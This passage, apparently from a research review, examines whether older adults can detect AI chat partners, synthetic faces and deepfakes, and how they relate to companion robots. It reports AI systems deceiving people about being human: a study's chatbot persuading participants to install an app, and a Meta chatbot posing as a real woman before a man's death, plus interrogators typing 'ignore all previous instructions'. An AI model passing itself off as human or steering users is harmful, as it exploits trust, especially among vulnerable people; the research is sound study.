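Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found that informal writing can be a very misleading clue. They ran a three-party test in Finnish, in which ChatGPT 5.2 played a Finn aged 18 to 35. They had expected ChatGPT to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal written language. In their final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided. Sixteen judges at some point treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Of the 23 judgements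 in which they did so, two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

Judges in the Finnish games did no better than chance, even though the games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. This counts against Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that machines pass because five minutes is too short, but two features of the design made the task harder. Each participant had to answer another judge's questions while asking their own, and the machine matched the length of the human's answers. The people who registered were aged 19 to 65, with an average of 37, but the researchers did not link ages to results.

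### Friendly questions no longer reveal much

Interrogators in the three-party test made small talk in 61% of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 2024, interrogators who asked about human experience were right 75% of the time, but in the three-party test these questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models can answer them easily because so much of their training text describes experiences like being in love.

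The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. They may have been better interrogators in general, so copying their tactics might not help. Few people would use these tactics on a new acquaintance anyway. Older adults may have decades of practice at judging strangers, but most of it will have come from friendly conversation, which machines now imitate well.

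Personal questions can help. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on a witness's memories, tastes and feelings were right somewhat more often than wrong. Shared family knowledge, such as the name of a grandson's old dog, might help more. The undergraduates had less in common with each other than relatives do, and that common ground gave them limited protection. In 69% of games, they judged GPT-4.5, playing a 19-year-old, to be the human instead of a fellow student.

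### When nobody has mentioned AI

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that the strangers they talk to online are human. Interrogators in a Turing test doubt this from the start, but someone who gets an unexpected friendly message usually does not.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine offers an explanation in his truth-default theory. He argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be a lie. This usually works well because most of what people tell each other is true. People begin to doubt when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts known facts, or a warning from someone else. Even then, they may go back to believing if they find no firm evidence of a lie.

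Truth-default theory is about honesty, but the same reasoning applies to machines. Someone who gets a message from "Anna" assumes that a person called Anna wrote it, and may never start weighing the evidence. A Turing test asks people to judge from the start, so it can't show whether it takes more to make older adults suspicious than younger adults. The theory describes people in general and gives no particular reason to expect an age difference.

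In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied people who had no reason to expect an AI. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each participant would message two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a member of the university's staff, and the other was an AI system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

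Twenty-two people finished the study. They trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. They also sent the AI most of their messages, and one participant called it "a very good listener".

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The human partners had only six hours of training and were doing this as part of their ordinary job, and Gressel and colleagues accept that experienced fraudsters would probably do better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money.

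Some participants briefly became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said that he was typing between work projects. Nearly everyone who had doubts eventually decided that the partner was human. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, participants readily accepted an apology for being forgetful. Truth-default theory predicts that people will return to belief in this way when they find no solid evidence for their suspicion.

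After the seven days, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight may explain why the answer then seemed obvious, but guessing alone would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so there must have been real differences between the partners' messages. Participants had no reason to ask during the week whether either partner was an AI. Once they knew that exactly one was, they could compare the two, as interrogators do in a three-party test.

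A warning on the first day might not have worked as well. By the end, participants had a week of messages to look back on and knew that one partner was an AI. A general warning that some chat partners online are machines gives much less information, and the partner can still deny being one.

The study had only 22 participants, aged from 18 to over 65, which is too few to compare age groups. Most had a university degree. Gressel and colleagues argue that people with less digital experience would be even easier to deceive. This is plausible for older adults who rarely go online, though the Turing tests provide only weak evidence of a link between experience with chatbots and the ability to detect them. A week of attentive messages might also mean more to a lonely person of any age than to a busy one.

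### Some chat partners are people writing with AI

The WhatsApp study imitated romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals build a friendship or romance over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked on such scams in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job. The researchers found them largely through charities and survivor networks, so the interviews may not represent the whole industry.

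In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust by text. Gressel and colleagues consider this work easy to automate. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies that they pasted into the chat. None reported that an AI handled the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than AI. They also said senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

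"Is it a machine?" has no simple answer in these conversations, because a victim may be reading sentences that ChatGPT wrote and a trafficked worker sent. If the victim asks whether the other person is real, the worker can truthfully say yes and could prove it with a phone call. Someone who is good at recognising AI-written text might become suspicious, but many honest people also use AI to translate or tidy up their messages.

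The interviews also show that the fraudsters preferred people who had savings, seemed lonely and answered quickly. Workers asked early on about a person's job, family, daily routine and investing experience, then dropped those who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts. A retired widower with a pension and free afternoons could fit the preferred profile well, but so could a divorced 45-year-old engineer.

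## Can older adults tell AI-generated faces and video from real ones?

People often check who they are talking to online by looking at the person's face. Someone who gets friendly messages from "Anna" can look at her profile picture, and a grandmother who doubts a text from a new number can ask for a video call. Both checks can fail, because image generators can now make portraits of people who don't exist and face-swapping software can put one person's face on another during a live call.

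Recognizing an AI-generated face doesn't show whether a person or an AI is writing, since a human fraudster can use an AI-generated portrait and an AI can use a stolen photograph. The skill also seems to be separate from recognizing a synthetic voice. Ivory and colleagues tested their 18-to-30-year-old participants on both faces and voices, and found no evidence that people who were better at one task were better at the other. The age gap for voices is therefore a poor guide to the age gap for faces.

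### Accuracy with portraits fell after people's thirties

For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran an online game from August 2025 to January 2026 in which 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 judged portraits one at a time, with no time limit. Each player saw ten real photographs and ten AI portraits, five from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. To make the AI portraits, the researchers had each system describe a real photograph and then generate a new picture from that description. Players first practised on four portraits and learned the right answers.

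They were right 85% of the time on average, but accuracy fell with age. The figures by decade come from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which mainly compares people with 19 AI models:

| Age | People | Correct | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
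| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

The two papers are not independent evidence, because the later one reuses the public records of the same game and adds no new human data. Its total is three people higher than the earlier paper's. The researchers have not explained the difference, but it hardly changes the results.

Older players were less able to tell the two kinds of portrait apart, and people in their sixties got about a third of each kind wrong. Average response bias was close to zero at every age, so older players weren't just calling everything real. The true gap in sensitivity may be somewhat larger than the table shows. With only ten portraits of each kind, a perfect score gives a d′ of about 3.4 after the usual adjustment, so the game couldn't measure the full ability of its best players, most of whom were young.

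The estimate for people in their sixties is less precise than the others because it is based on 79 players. Their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 70%. Nobody in the study was over 69. Players found the game through online communities and social media, so the sample probably left out many older people who would have done worse.

### Screens and confidence explain part of the decline

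On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.61 percentage points for each year of age, compared with 0.23 points on computers. Over a 40-year age difference, that would be a drop of about 24 points on a phone and nine on a computer.

A small screen could hide the skin texture and other fine detail that reveal a fake, especially from someone who needs reading glasses, and players couldn't zoom in. But players chose their own devices, and a 65-year-old who plays an online game on a computer may differ in other ways from one who plays on a phone. Few of the computer users were over 40.

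Using a computer seems to have helped older players mostly with the easier images, which is another reason not to put too much weight on the screen. ChatGPT-4o portraits were harder to spot than Imagen 3 portraits on both devices. For ChatGPT-4o portraits, accuracy fell by 0.76 points per year of age on phones and 0.63 on computers, which is not a large difference. For Imagen 3 portraits, it fell by 0.48 points on phones and only 0.10 on computers.

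After the game, but before seeing their scores, players rated their confidence in detecting AI images. Older players were less confident, and less confident players were less accurate. In a mediation analysis of the phone users, confidence accounted for about a sixth of the link between age and accuracy and exposure to AI for about a twentieth, leaving most of the link unexplained.

Kim and Kim suggest that uncertainty may have contributed to older players' mistakes. But the players could easily have reported low confidence because they had just struggled to judge 20 portraits. If so, encouraging older people to feel more confident wouldn't make them more accurate. Confidence can also be misplaced. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified about 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but felt equally confident about both.

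Women over 50 who played on phones scored about eight points below men in their fifties and 16 points below men in their sixties, and their confidence also fell faster with age. Computer users showed no such difference, but too few of them were over 50 to rule one out. Kim and Kim don't know the cause and suggest that future studies look at people's experience with AI tools and their confidence with technology generally.

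### Some fakes look more real than photographs

Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, included considerably older people. While lying in a brain scanner, 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 looked at 80 faces. Half were real photographs from the collection that Kim and Kim also used, and half were made with StyleGAN2, an image generator from about 2020. Participants saw each face for three seconds, then had three more seconds to rate it from 0 (certainly fake) to 10 (certainly real).

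Both groups rated AI-generated faces as more real than photographs of real people, an effect researchers call hyperrealism. The effect was much stronger in the older group, which gave the fakes an average rating of 6.3 and the real faces 5.2. The younger group's averages were 5.4 for the fakes and 5.2 for the real faces.

The older adults responded to something in the generated faces but mistook it for a sign of authenticity. If they had been guessing, they would have rated generated and real faces the same. They also weren't simply more trusting of pictures, because the two groups rated real faces almost identically.

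Washburn and colleagues suggest averageness as the explanation. AI generators tend to produce typical-looking faces, which feel familiar, and earlier research indicates that older adults rely more on familiarity when making judgements. This is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure how familiar or typical each face seemed.

In the scans, the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice signs of untrustworthiness, was less active when participants looked at fakes and when they rated a face as more real. The researchers found no age difference in this pattern, so it doesn't explain why the older group found the fakes more convincing.

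The time limit may have forced people to rely on first impressions. But missed deadlines can't explain the older group's high average rating of 6.3, because the program recorded the midpoint of 5 for anyone who did not answer, which would have lowered the average.

The result is harder to apply to current images. StyleGAN2 learned from the same photograph collection that supplied the real faces, and the researchers discarded any fakes with obvious flaws. They also replaced every background with plain grey, so participants could not look for mistakes there. Newer generators can make pictures that are easier to recognise as fake. About two-thirds of Kim and Kim's players said they had looked for a painting-like quality, and many people had probably seen ChatGPT's style before. Older adults may therefore do better with portraits from 2025 than with those from 2020, though neither result predicts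 how well they would do with generators from late 2026.

*Detection of AI-Generated Images*, a conference abstract by Velazquez, Flores-Cruz and Roque (2024), reports a different pattern of mistakes in a smaller study of 190 adults. People aged 60 to 89 mistook 43% of real images for AI-generated ones, compared with 31% for people aged 18 to 39, but the groups did not differ in how often they caught AI-generated images. The researchers suggest that older adults' extra suspicion might protect them, but the results suggest instead that older adults were less able to tell real images from fake ones.

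### Age may matter less when nearly everyone is guessing

Frank, Herbert and colleagues surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in 2022 for *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), which compared three media. Each person judged one medium, either speech recordings, faces or news articles, and half of the items were AI-generated. The AI-generated speech came from a text-to-speech system, the faces from StyleGAN2 and the articles from GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

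Age made a clear difference only for German recordings. Estimated accuracy, adjusted for other factors, fell from 69% in the youngest group (18 to 34) to 51% in the oldest (65 and over). Any differences for faces and articles were small. Among Germans who judged faces, for example, accuracy went from 47% to 44%.

The researchers think the German recordings were of lower quality and sounded more robotic. Younger listeners could use these flaws to spot the fakes, while the oldest listeners' accuracy was close to chance. For the other material, as with the best voice clones, people of all ages were close to chance, so there was little room for an age gap.

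By contrast, computer users in Kim and Kim's study recognised 92% of the Imagen 3 portraits, and their accuracy hardly changed with age, probably because nearly everyone found the task easy. The ChatGPT-4o portraits were harder to recognise, and accuracy fell more steeply with age. The age gap in accuracy may therefore be largest for moderately difficult fakes, which younger people usually catch and older people often miss.

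Washburn and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. Their younger participants did no better than guessing, but the older ones still did worse. Frank and colleagues used the same generator and found very little effect of age on faces. Their survey had 466 participants aged 65 or over across the three media, more than the other portrait studies had, though only 23 were in China. They let people answer at their own pace and used only 16 pairs of faces. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

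Time pressure alone can't explain why some studies find an age gap and others don't. Kim and Kim set no time limit, and among participants who used phones, the older ones took longer than the younger ones but were still less accurate.

### Two video studies seem to contradict each other

A result from 2023 suggests that older people are better at spotting deepfakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues tested British adults, who averaged about 45 years of age, with a convincing deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. All participants first watched a one-minute interview with the real Cruise. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups:

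| Group | People | What they watched | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 361 | Five real videos | None |
| Unwarned | 354 | Four real videos and the deepfake | None |
| Warned | 365 | Four real videos and the deepfake | "At least one" is a deepfake |

The researchers asked the first two groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, and about a third of each said yes (34.1% of the control group and 32.9% of the group that saw the deepfake). Without a warning, the deepfake raised no more suspicion than an ordinary video of Cruise.

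The warning made many people suspicious, but it didn't show them which video to suspect. When the warned group had to say which videos were fake, only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone. A person choosing one video at random would have been right 20% of the time. Another 45% picked more than one video, so they labelled at least one real video as fake.

In the warned group, each additional ten years of age was associated with a 3.3-point increase in correct answers, with a plausible range from under one point to about six. Familiarity with Cruise, prior awareness of deepfakes and self-rated social media skill made no detectable difference.

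This advantage may have come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if the participant chose the deepfake and none of the four real videos, so anyone who tended to suspect several videos did badly. Suppose two viewers are equally able to tell deepfakes from real videos (a d′ of 0.8), but one is more suspicious. The more suspicious viewer flags the deepfake 60% of the time and each real video 29% of the time, while the other flags them 40% and 15% of the time. If they judge each video separately, the more suspicious viewer answers correctly about 15% of the time and the other about 21%, even though the second viewer misses more deepfakes.

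Results from the participants who got no warning give some support to this explanation. Among them, reports of anything odd were 5.3 points lower for each additional ten years of age. Younger people reported more oddities even when all five videos were real, and the gap was no wider when one was a deepfake. They were therefore more suspicious of video in general but no better at noticing the fake.

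Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, appear to have found the opposite effect of age. They showed several groups, including a nationally representative sample of 761 American adults, short videos of four people speaking about climate change. Each participant saw every speaker once, in either a real video or a deepfake that reversed the speaker's views. The adults in the national sample correctly identified 46% of the deepfakes, 11 percentage points below their rate for the real videos.

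The researchers report that each extra year of age made adults 0.6 percentage points less likely to identify a deepfake. But their estimate measures how the gap between accuracy on deepfakes and on real videos changed with age. That gap would also grow if older viewers were more inclined to answer "real", because they would miss more deepfakes and correctly accept more real videos.

A greater readiness to accept videos as real could therefore produce both results. It would lower older viewers' scores on Doss and colleagues' deepfakes and raise them in the Cruise experiment, where calling even one real video fake made the answer wrong. Neither study shows that older viewers are better or worse at telling real videos from fake ones. Kim and Kim's portraits provide stronger evidence on that point, because a later analysis separated sensitivity from response bias, but still portraits have no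 movement or sound.

### One celebrity clip is a narrow test

Even with better scoring, the Cruise experiment would be weak evidence about deepfakes in general because it used only one. Detection rates vary widely between videos. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people spotted 71% of "easy" deepfakes and 25% of "very difficult" ones. Doss and colleagues also found large differences between their four speakers. For one speaker, adults were 39 points less accurate on the deepfake than on the real video.

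Knowing the person in a video sometimes helps people spot a deepfake. In Doss and colleagues' study, adults who said they had used their knowledge of a speaker's views were about 22 percentage points more likely to recognise a deepfake, though this estimate is uncertain. For example, a video of a climate activist denying climate change is suspicious even if it looks real. Knowing the actor didn't help with the Cruise deepfake, which may be because its content was neutral.

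Familiarity with a face may even make a deepfake harder to spot. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people correctly judged only 23% of deepfakes of familiar celebrities. The researchers suggest this is partly because people are overconfident and readily accept a face they recognise. But a grandmother knows much more about how her grandson talks and moves than about how a celebrity does, and no experiment has tested older adults on deepfakes of their own relatives.

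Hearing might also matter for some older viewers, since videos usually have sound. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) compared hearing people with deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Among the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, older people were less accurate at judging clips. The researchers found no such link among the hearing participants, but there were only 31 of them, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. It suggests that future studies should measure hearing when they compare age groups on video, as well as on recorded speech.

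### Live video calls remain untested with older viewers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether older adults notice a deepfake during a live video call. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes two kinds of live deepfake. Face swaps replace the caller's face with someone else's, and face puppetry uses the caller's movements to animate another person's face. The paper proposes having software show a pattern on the shared screen and look for its reflection in the caller's eyes.

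Later work has also focused on software. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested interactive checks against two live face-swapping tools, with six people on camera. It did not test whether a person watching the call would notice anything wrong.

A live call could be easier to judge than a recorded clip, because the viewer can ask questions and watch how the caller reacts. But an older person might be watching on a phone, where Kim and Kim's older players had the most trouble, and might blame a blurred or frozen face on a poor connection. The caller might also be crying and asking for money, which leaves the viewer little attention for checking the edges of the face.

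## Do older adults see AI systems as more like people?

The experiments on voices, chats and faces tested whether people mistake a machine for a human. But people who know they are dealing with a machine can still thank it, confide in it or miss it when it breaks.

*To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) tells the story of Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State who owns an ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. When firefighters delivered it in 2023, one told her she would love "her". "It," Worrell replied. "Not her." Later, a storm cut off her electricity and the robot slumped forward. She told her yoga friends that the sight "broke my heart".

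Worrell always knew the robot was a machine, so she would pass a test of whether she could tell an AI from a person. She watched the firefighters assemble it, still calls it "my robot", and wondered aloud whether her reaction was silly.

### Why people respond socially to machines

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors" (CASA). In their view, people automatically apply social rules such as politeness to any machine that behaves a little like a person. For most of human evolution, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain has had no time to develop a separate response to machines that do.

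*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original politeness experiment. Stanford students used a tutoring program that finished by praising its own teaching. Ten students then rated the program on the same computer, and ten rated it on an identical computer in another room. People tend to soften a judgement when they give it to someone's face, and the students did the same for the computer, with an average rating of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. They did this although the program had no voice or face and never called itself "I".

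Nass and Moon later argued that anthropomorphism could not explain results like these. Nass's group used the word to mean a conscious belief that a machine has human qualities, whereas CASA describes an automatic reaction that doesn't require that belief. They also thought the reaction was the same regardless of age or experience, so the original version of CASA predicts no difference between older and younger adults.

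Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people and found no sign of politeness, with an average rating of 5.7 on both computers. People may now assume that all computers are connected, and so have been equally polite to both. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts this for desktop computers but expects CASA to hold for chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues.

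If novelty makes people respond socially to chatbots, older adults who have rarely used one might do so more than younger people, and the difference would fade as they got used to chatbots. Heyselaar's experiment can't test this because its participants were 23 years old on average.

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a different theory in 2007, which sets out when people anthropomorphise and when they don't. It has three factors:

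- **Knowledge.** People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of a machine, especially if they have no better account of how it works.
- **The wish to understand.** Someone who needs to predict what a confusing device will do next may explain its behaviour by moods and intentions.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact look for it elsewhere, so loneliness should increase anthropomorphism.

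An older adult who knows little about AI and has recently lost a partner would therefore be likely to see a chatbot as human-like. But age has no role of its own in the theory, so a lonely student should anthropomorphise more than an 80-year-old with a busy social life. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies with older people, gives some support to the prediction about loneliness. It describes research in which lonelier users were more likely to greet a talking device as they would a person.

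### The youngest adults stand out, not the oldest

Cohn and colleagues compared ages most directly. They told 1,485 American participants that a system would answer questions about work, health and general facts, so nobody had to work out whether it was a machine. Each person sent 20 prewritten questions, such as whether it was safe to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol, and got prewritten answers that looked like a chatbot's.

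The researchers varied two features at random. About half the participants only read the answers, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

Participants then rated the system on five scales, which ran from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent. The researchers added these ratings into a single score with a maximum of 25:

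| Generation | Age | People | Difference from the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18 to 26 | 352 | −1.14 |
| Millennials | 27 to 42 | 375 | +0.46 |
| Gen X | 43 to 57 | 378 | about +0.2, not significant |
| Baby Boomers | 58 to 77 | 380 | +0.47 |

Baby Boomers scored the same as Millennials, which suggests that people don't simply become more credulous with age. The pattern looks more like scepticism among people under 27 than credulity among people over 58. An earlier study that Cohn and colleagues cite found a similar divide, with Gen Z rating a customer service chatbot as less human-like than Millennials did.

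The gap between Gen Z and Baby Boomers was also modest. Based on the published figures, it was about 0.4 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Baby Boomer would give a higher score than a randomly chosen member of Gen Z about 60% of the time.

These results make the earlier findings on synthetic speech harder to interpret. Herrmann's 2023 study compared only two age groups, so it can't show whether the older listeners were unusually likely to hear WaveNet voices as human-like or the younger ones were unusually unlikely to.

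Cohn and colleagues found that ratings on the "human-like" and "lifelike" scales, taken separately, rose steadily from the youngest participants to the oldest. But neither effect remained significant once they controlled for education, race, ethnicity and gender, which differed a great deal between the generations. For example, half of the Gen Z participants were Hispanic or Latino, compared with 5% of the Baby Boomers. The apparent effect of age may therefore partly reflect these demographic differences.

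On the combined score, the results for Gen Z and Baby Boomers held after this check, but the result for Millennials weakened and was no longer significant. Among the five separate scales, the generations still differed only on consciousness, where Gen Z gave the system lower ratings. The evidence that Gen Z is sceptical is therefore stronger than the evidence that Baby Boomers and Millennials are exactly alike.

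Hearing a voice raised the combined score by about half a point, and it did so at every age. This counts against the idea that a human-sounding voice affects older people especially strongly. The word "I" made no difference, perhaps because participants stopped noticing an opening line they had seen 20 times. One Baby Boomer thought the system seemed like a real person because its voice "sounded real and not robot like", while another found it "more like a search engine".

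Nobody over 77 took part in the study, so its findings don't cover the oldest adults. The participants' ages also fit a survey carried out in about 2023, before many people had held a spoken conversation with a chatbot, and the single ready-made answer used in the study is very different from such a conversation. Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes voice assistants and chatbots. The company has kept the data private, which makes the results harder for others to check, though not necessarily wrong.

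Seeing a system as human-like is also different from believing it, and the generations' ratings of trust and accuracy followed another pattern.

### Living with a talking robot

Companion robots give older people much longer to form an impression. One of them, ElliQ, looks like a small desk lamp next to a tablet, and unlike a smart speaker it often starts the conversation. Saslow explains that its software estimates how likely the owner is to respond, using an "availability score" from 0 to 100. The robot speaks if the score is high, but may only move or pulse its light if the score is slightly lower. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, has shipped a few thousand since 2023, mostly through charities and state agencies that give them to older people.

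Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, told investors that owners interact with ElliQ an average of 41 times a day. The company also analysed more than 100 owners' relationships with the robot and reported that a few treated it as a casual acquaintance, but most confided in it as a close friend, a therapist or a life partner. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in showing investors that people love the product.

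Owners' accounts show that attachment can last. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Anthony Niemiec, a widower in New York State who has had an ElliQ for about four years. He likes that it remembers details about him, though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. Novelty doesn't easily explain this. Heyselaar cites an experiment in which people's sense of intimacy with a chatbot declined over three weeks, whereas Worrell turned down the robot's jokes at first and grew fond of it later. But journalists tend to write about owners who became attached, not those who stopped using the robot.

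*Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (Kang, Kim and Pelish, 2026) offers a less selective view, though it draws on interviews with only nine people who had received the robot from a local agency. Seven had kept it and two had returned it, partly because they worried about privacy. Participants said ElliQ helped with loneliness but not with physical health.

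None of these accounts describes an owner who thought the robot was a person, though older people may still speak of a robot as family. Satake and colleagues mention users who called Hyodol, a doll-like care robot, their "grandchild", but someone can say that about a doll or a dog without being confused about what it is.

### Do companion robots reduce loneliness?

The best-known claim is that ElliQ reduces loneliness by 95%. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) attributes the figure to a pilot with more than 800 people in New York State, and Small's *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (2026) repeats it. The claim sounds as if people became 95% less lonely.

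A survey on ElliQ's own blog suggests another meaning for the figure. The company sent questions to 278 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, and 173 answered. Of these, 95.9% reported that it had reduced their loneliness. The figure is therefore the share of respondents who reported any reduction, however small. They make up only about 60% of the people the company asked, and the survey left out anyone who gave up on the robot in the first month. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (2024) gives a lower figure of 80% for a study that also had 173 users and lasted 30 days.

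The survey had no comparison group either. Elizabeth Broadbent, a researcher who has studied ElliQ, told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial comparing the robot with something else.

Satake and colleagues combined ten studies of talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots that measured loneliness before and after use. Most participants in their full review of 17 studies were over 65. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate improvement. This too is a before-and-after comparison, so participants might have felt better because researchers visited them or because they expected to. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, the technology behind current chatbots, so the results mostly describe older, less capable systems.

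*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial with lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Half received a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. The 68 people who finished had an average age of 82, and all but four were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 points without it. The difference of 3.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half the seven points the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial.

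Trained staff, not an AI, listened to each message sent through BOCCO emo and wrote a reply, which the robot spoke aloud. A woman of 90 who said the conversations felt similar to talking with a person was, in a sense, talking with one. Murayama and Takase expect their results to apply to automated robots as well, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. They may be right, but participants said that having human operators made the conversations feel authentic. The control group got no extra contact, so the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of kind messages from staff.

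Results for automated robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved more among those with an AI care robot than among those without one. It also describes a study of the Hyodol robot in which the improvements were not statistically significant. In *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026), five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis lived with a talking robot for a year and a half. Their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve, but four of the five wanted to keep the robot, so people may enjoy a robot's company even if it doesn't measurably reduce their loneliness.

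### How human-like should a companion be?

One argument for human-like design is ease of use, since someone who can talk to a device in ordinary sentences doesn't have to learn menus or read small print. The five women in the case series used their robot in daily life with only occasional help, despite their illnesses, and rated it easy to use.

Older people also seem to like a friendly manner. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) showed 140 older adults illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin gave an older man reminders and emergency alerts, then explained why. Participants rated Robin's explanations more favourably when its manner was warm and agreeable. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which people aged 65 to 80 were more willing to accept a voice assistant that spoke informally, while formality made no difference to those aged 50 to 64. Robin's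 participants only judged scenes on a screen, though, and people who like a warm manner at first may find it irritating after living with a device for a month.

A companion can be friendly without looking or claiming to be human, and the makers of the robot ElliQ say they intended this. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's ethical guidelines. The robot has no face, by design, and must never pose as a human. If users seem confused, it should remind them that it is a robot. It also can't access or manage its owner's financial data, even if the owner asks, which limits the damage that misplaced trust could do.

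Skuler and another company employee helped write the paper, which analyzes what the company wrote, not how the robot behaves in people's homes. Saslow's account suggests that the robot's behavior doesn't always match what the company wrote. One of ElliQ's first remarks to Worrell was that it had been "worried" about being delivered to the wrong house. Skuler compares the robot to a teenage granddaughter, and gave investors an example in which it tells its owner that it has been thinking about her stomachache. An owner could know that ElliQ is a robot and still wrongly believe that it worries about her.

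The most serious objection to human-like design, and the least studied, is that people may mistake the AI for a person. In the worst known case, Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man of 76, died in 2025 after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had claimed to be a real woman. Satake and colleagues' review covered only people without cognitive impairment, and Murayama and Takase also excluded anyone with it, so most of the reassuring evidence comes from the people least likely to be confused.

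A robot that behaves like a person can annoy people in the same ways a person would. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots* reports that some older adults found unprompted remarks from ElliQ, a companion robot, intrusive, rude or patronising.

Dependence is another concern. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study of a robot based on a large language model, whose participants included 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. They saw the robot's potential as company but worried that it would replace human contact. ElliQ's guidelines address this by limiting how often the robot approaches its owner each day and having it encourage calls to family and friends. These guidelines are in some tension with Skuler's use of 41 daily interactions as a sign of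 success.

There is little evidence so far that companion robots crowd out other people. In the Japanese trial, participants had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives both before and after, whether or not they had a robot. But the trial lasted only four weeks, and its margin of error doesn't rule out a drop of seven contacts a month. Worrell grew closer to the women in her yoga class while she was growing fond of ElliQ.

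Losing the robot could also hurt people who depend on it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, an ElliQ costs $250 to start and at least $40 a month after that, unless a public programme pays. Worrell's is free because a regional charity covers the subscription as part of a pilot, but that funding could stop when the pilot ends.

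## Does older adults' trust in AI match how reliable it is?

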